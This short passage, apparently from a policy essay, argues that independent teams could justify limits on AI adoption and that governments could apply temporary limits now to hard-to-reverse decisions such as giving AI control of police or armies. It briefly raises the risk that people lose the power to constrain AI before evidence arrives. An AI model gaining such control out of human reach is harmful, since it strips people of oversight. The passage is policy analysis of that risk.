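Independent teams could also make broad limits easier to defend. Voters are unlikely to accept decades of slower growth to prevent a loss that nobody has measured, and if the teams found no loss, the limits might be unnecessary. But waiting for the teams' findings is risky if people could lose the power to impose limits before anyone has convincing evidence. Governments could apply temporary limits now to the few decisions that would be hardest to reverse, such as handing control of the police or army to AI, and use the teams' findings to decide whether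 to extend those limits.
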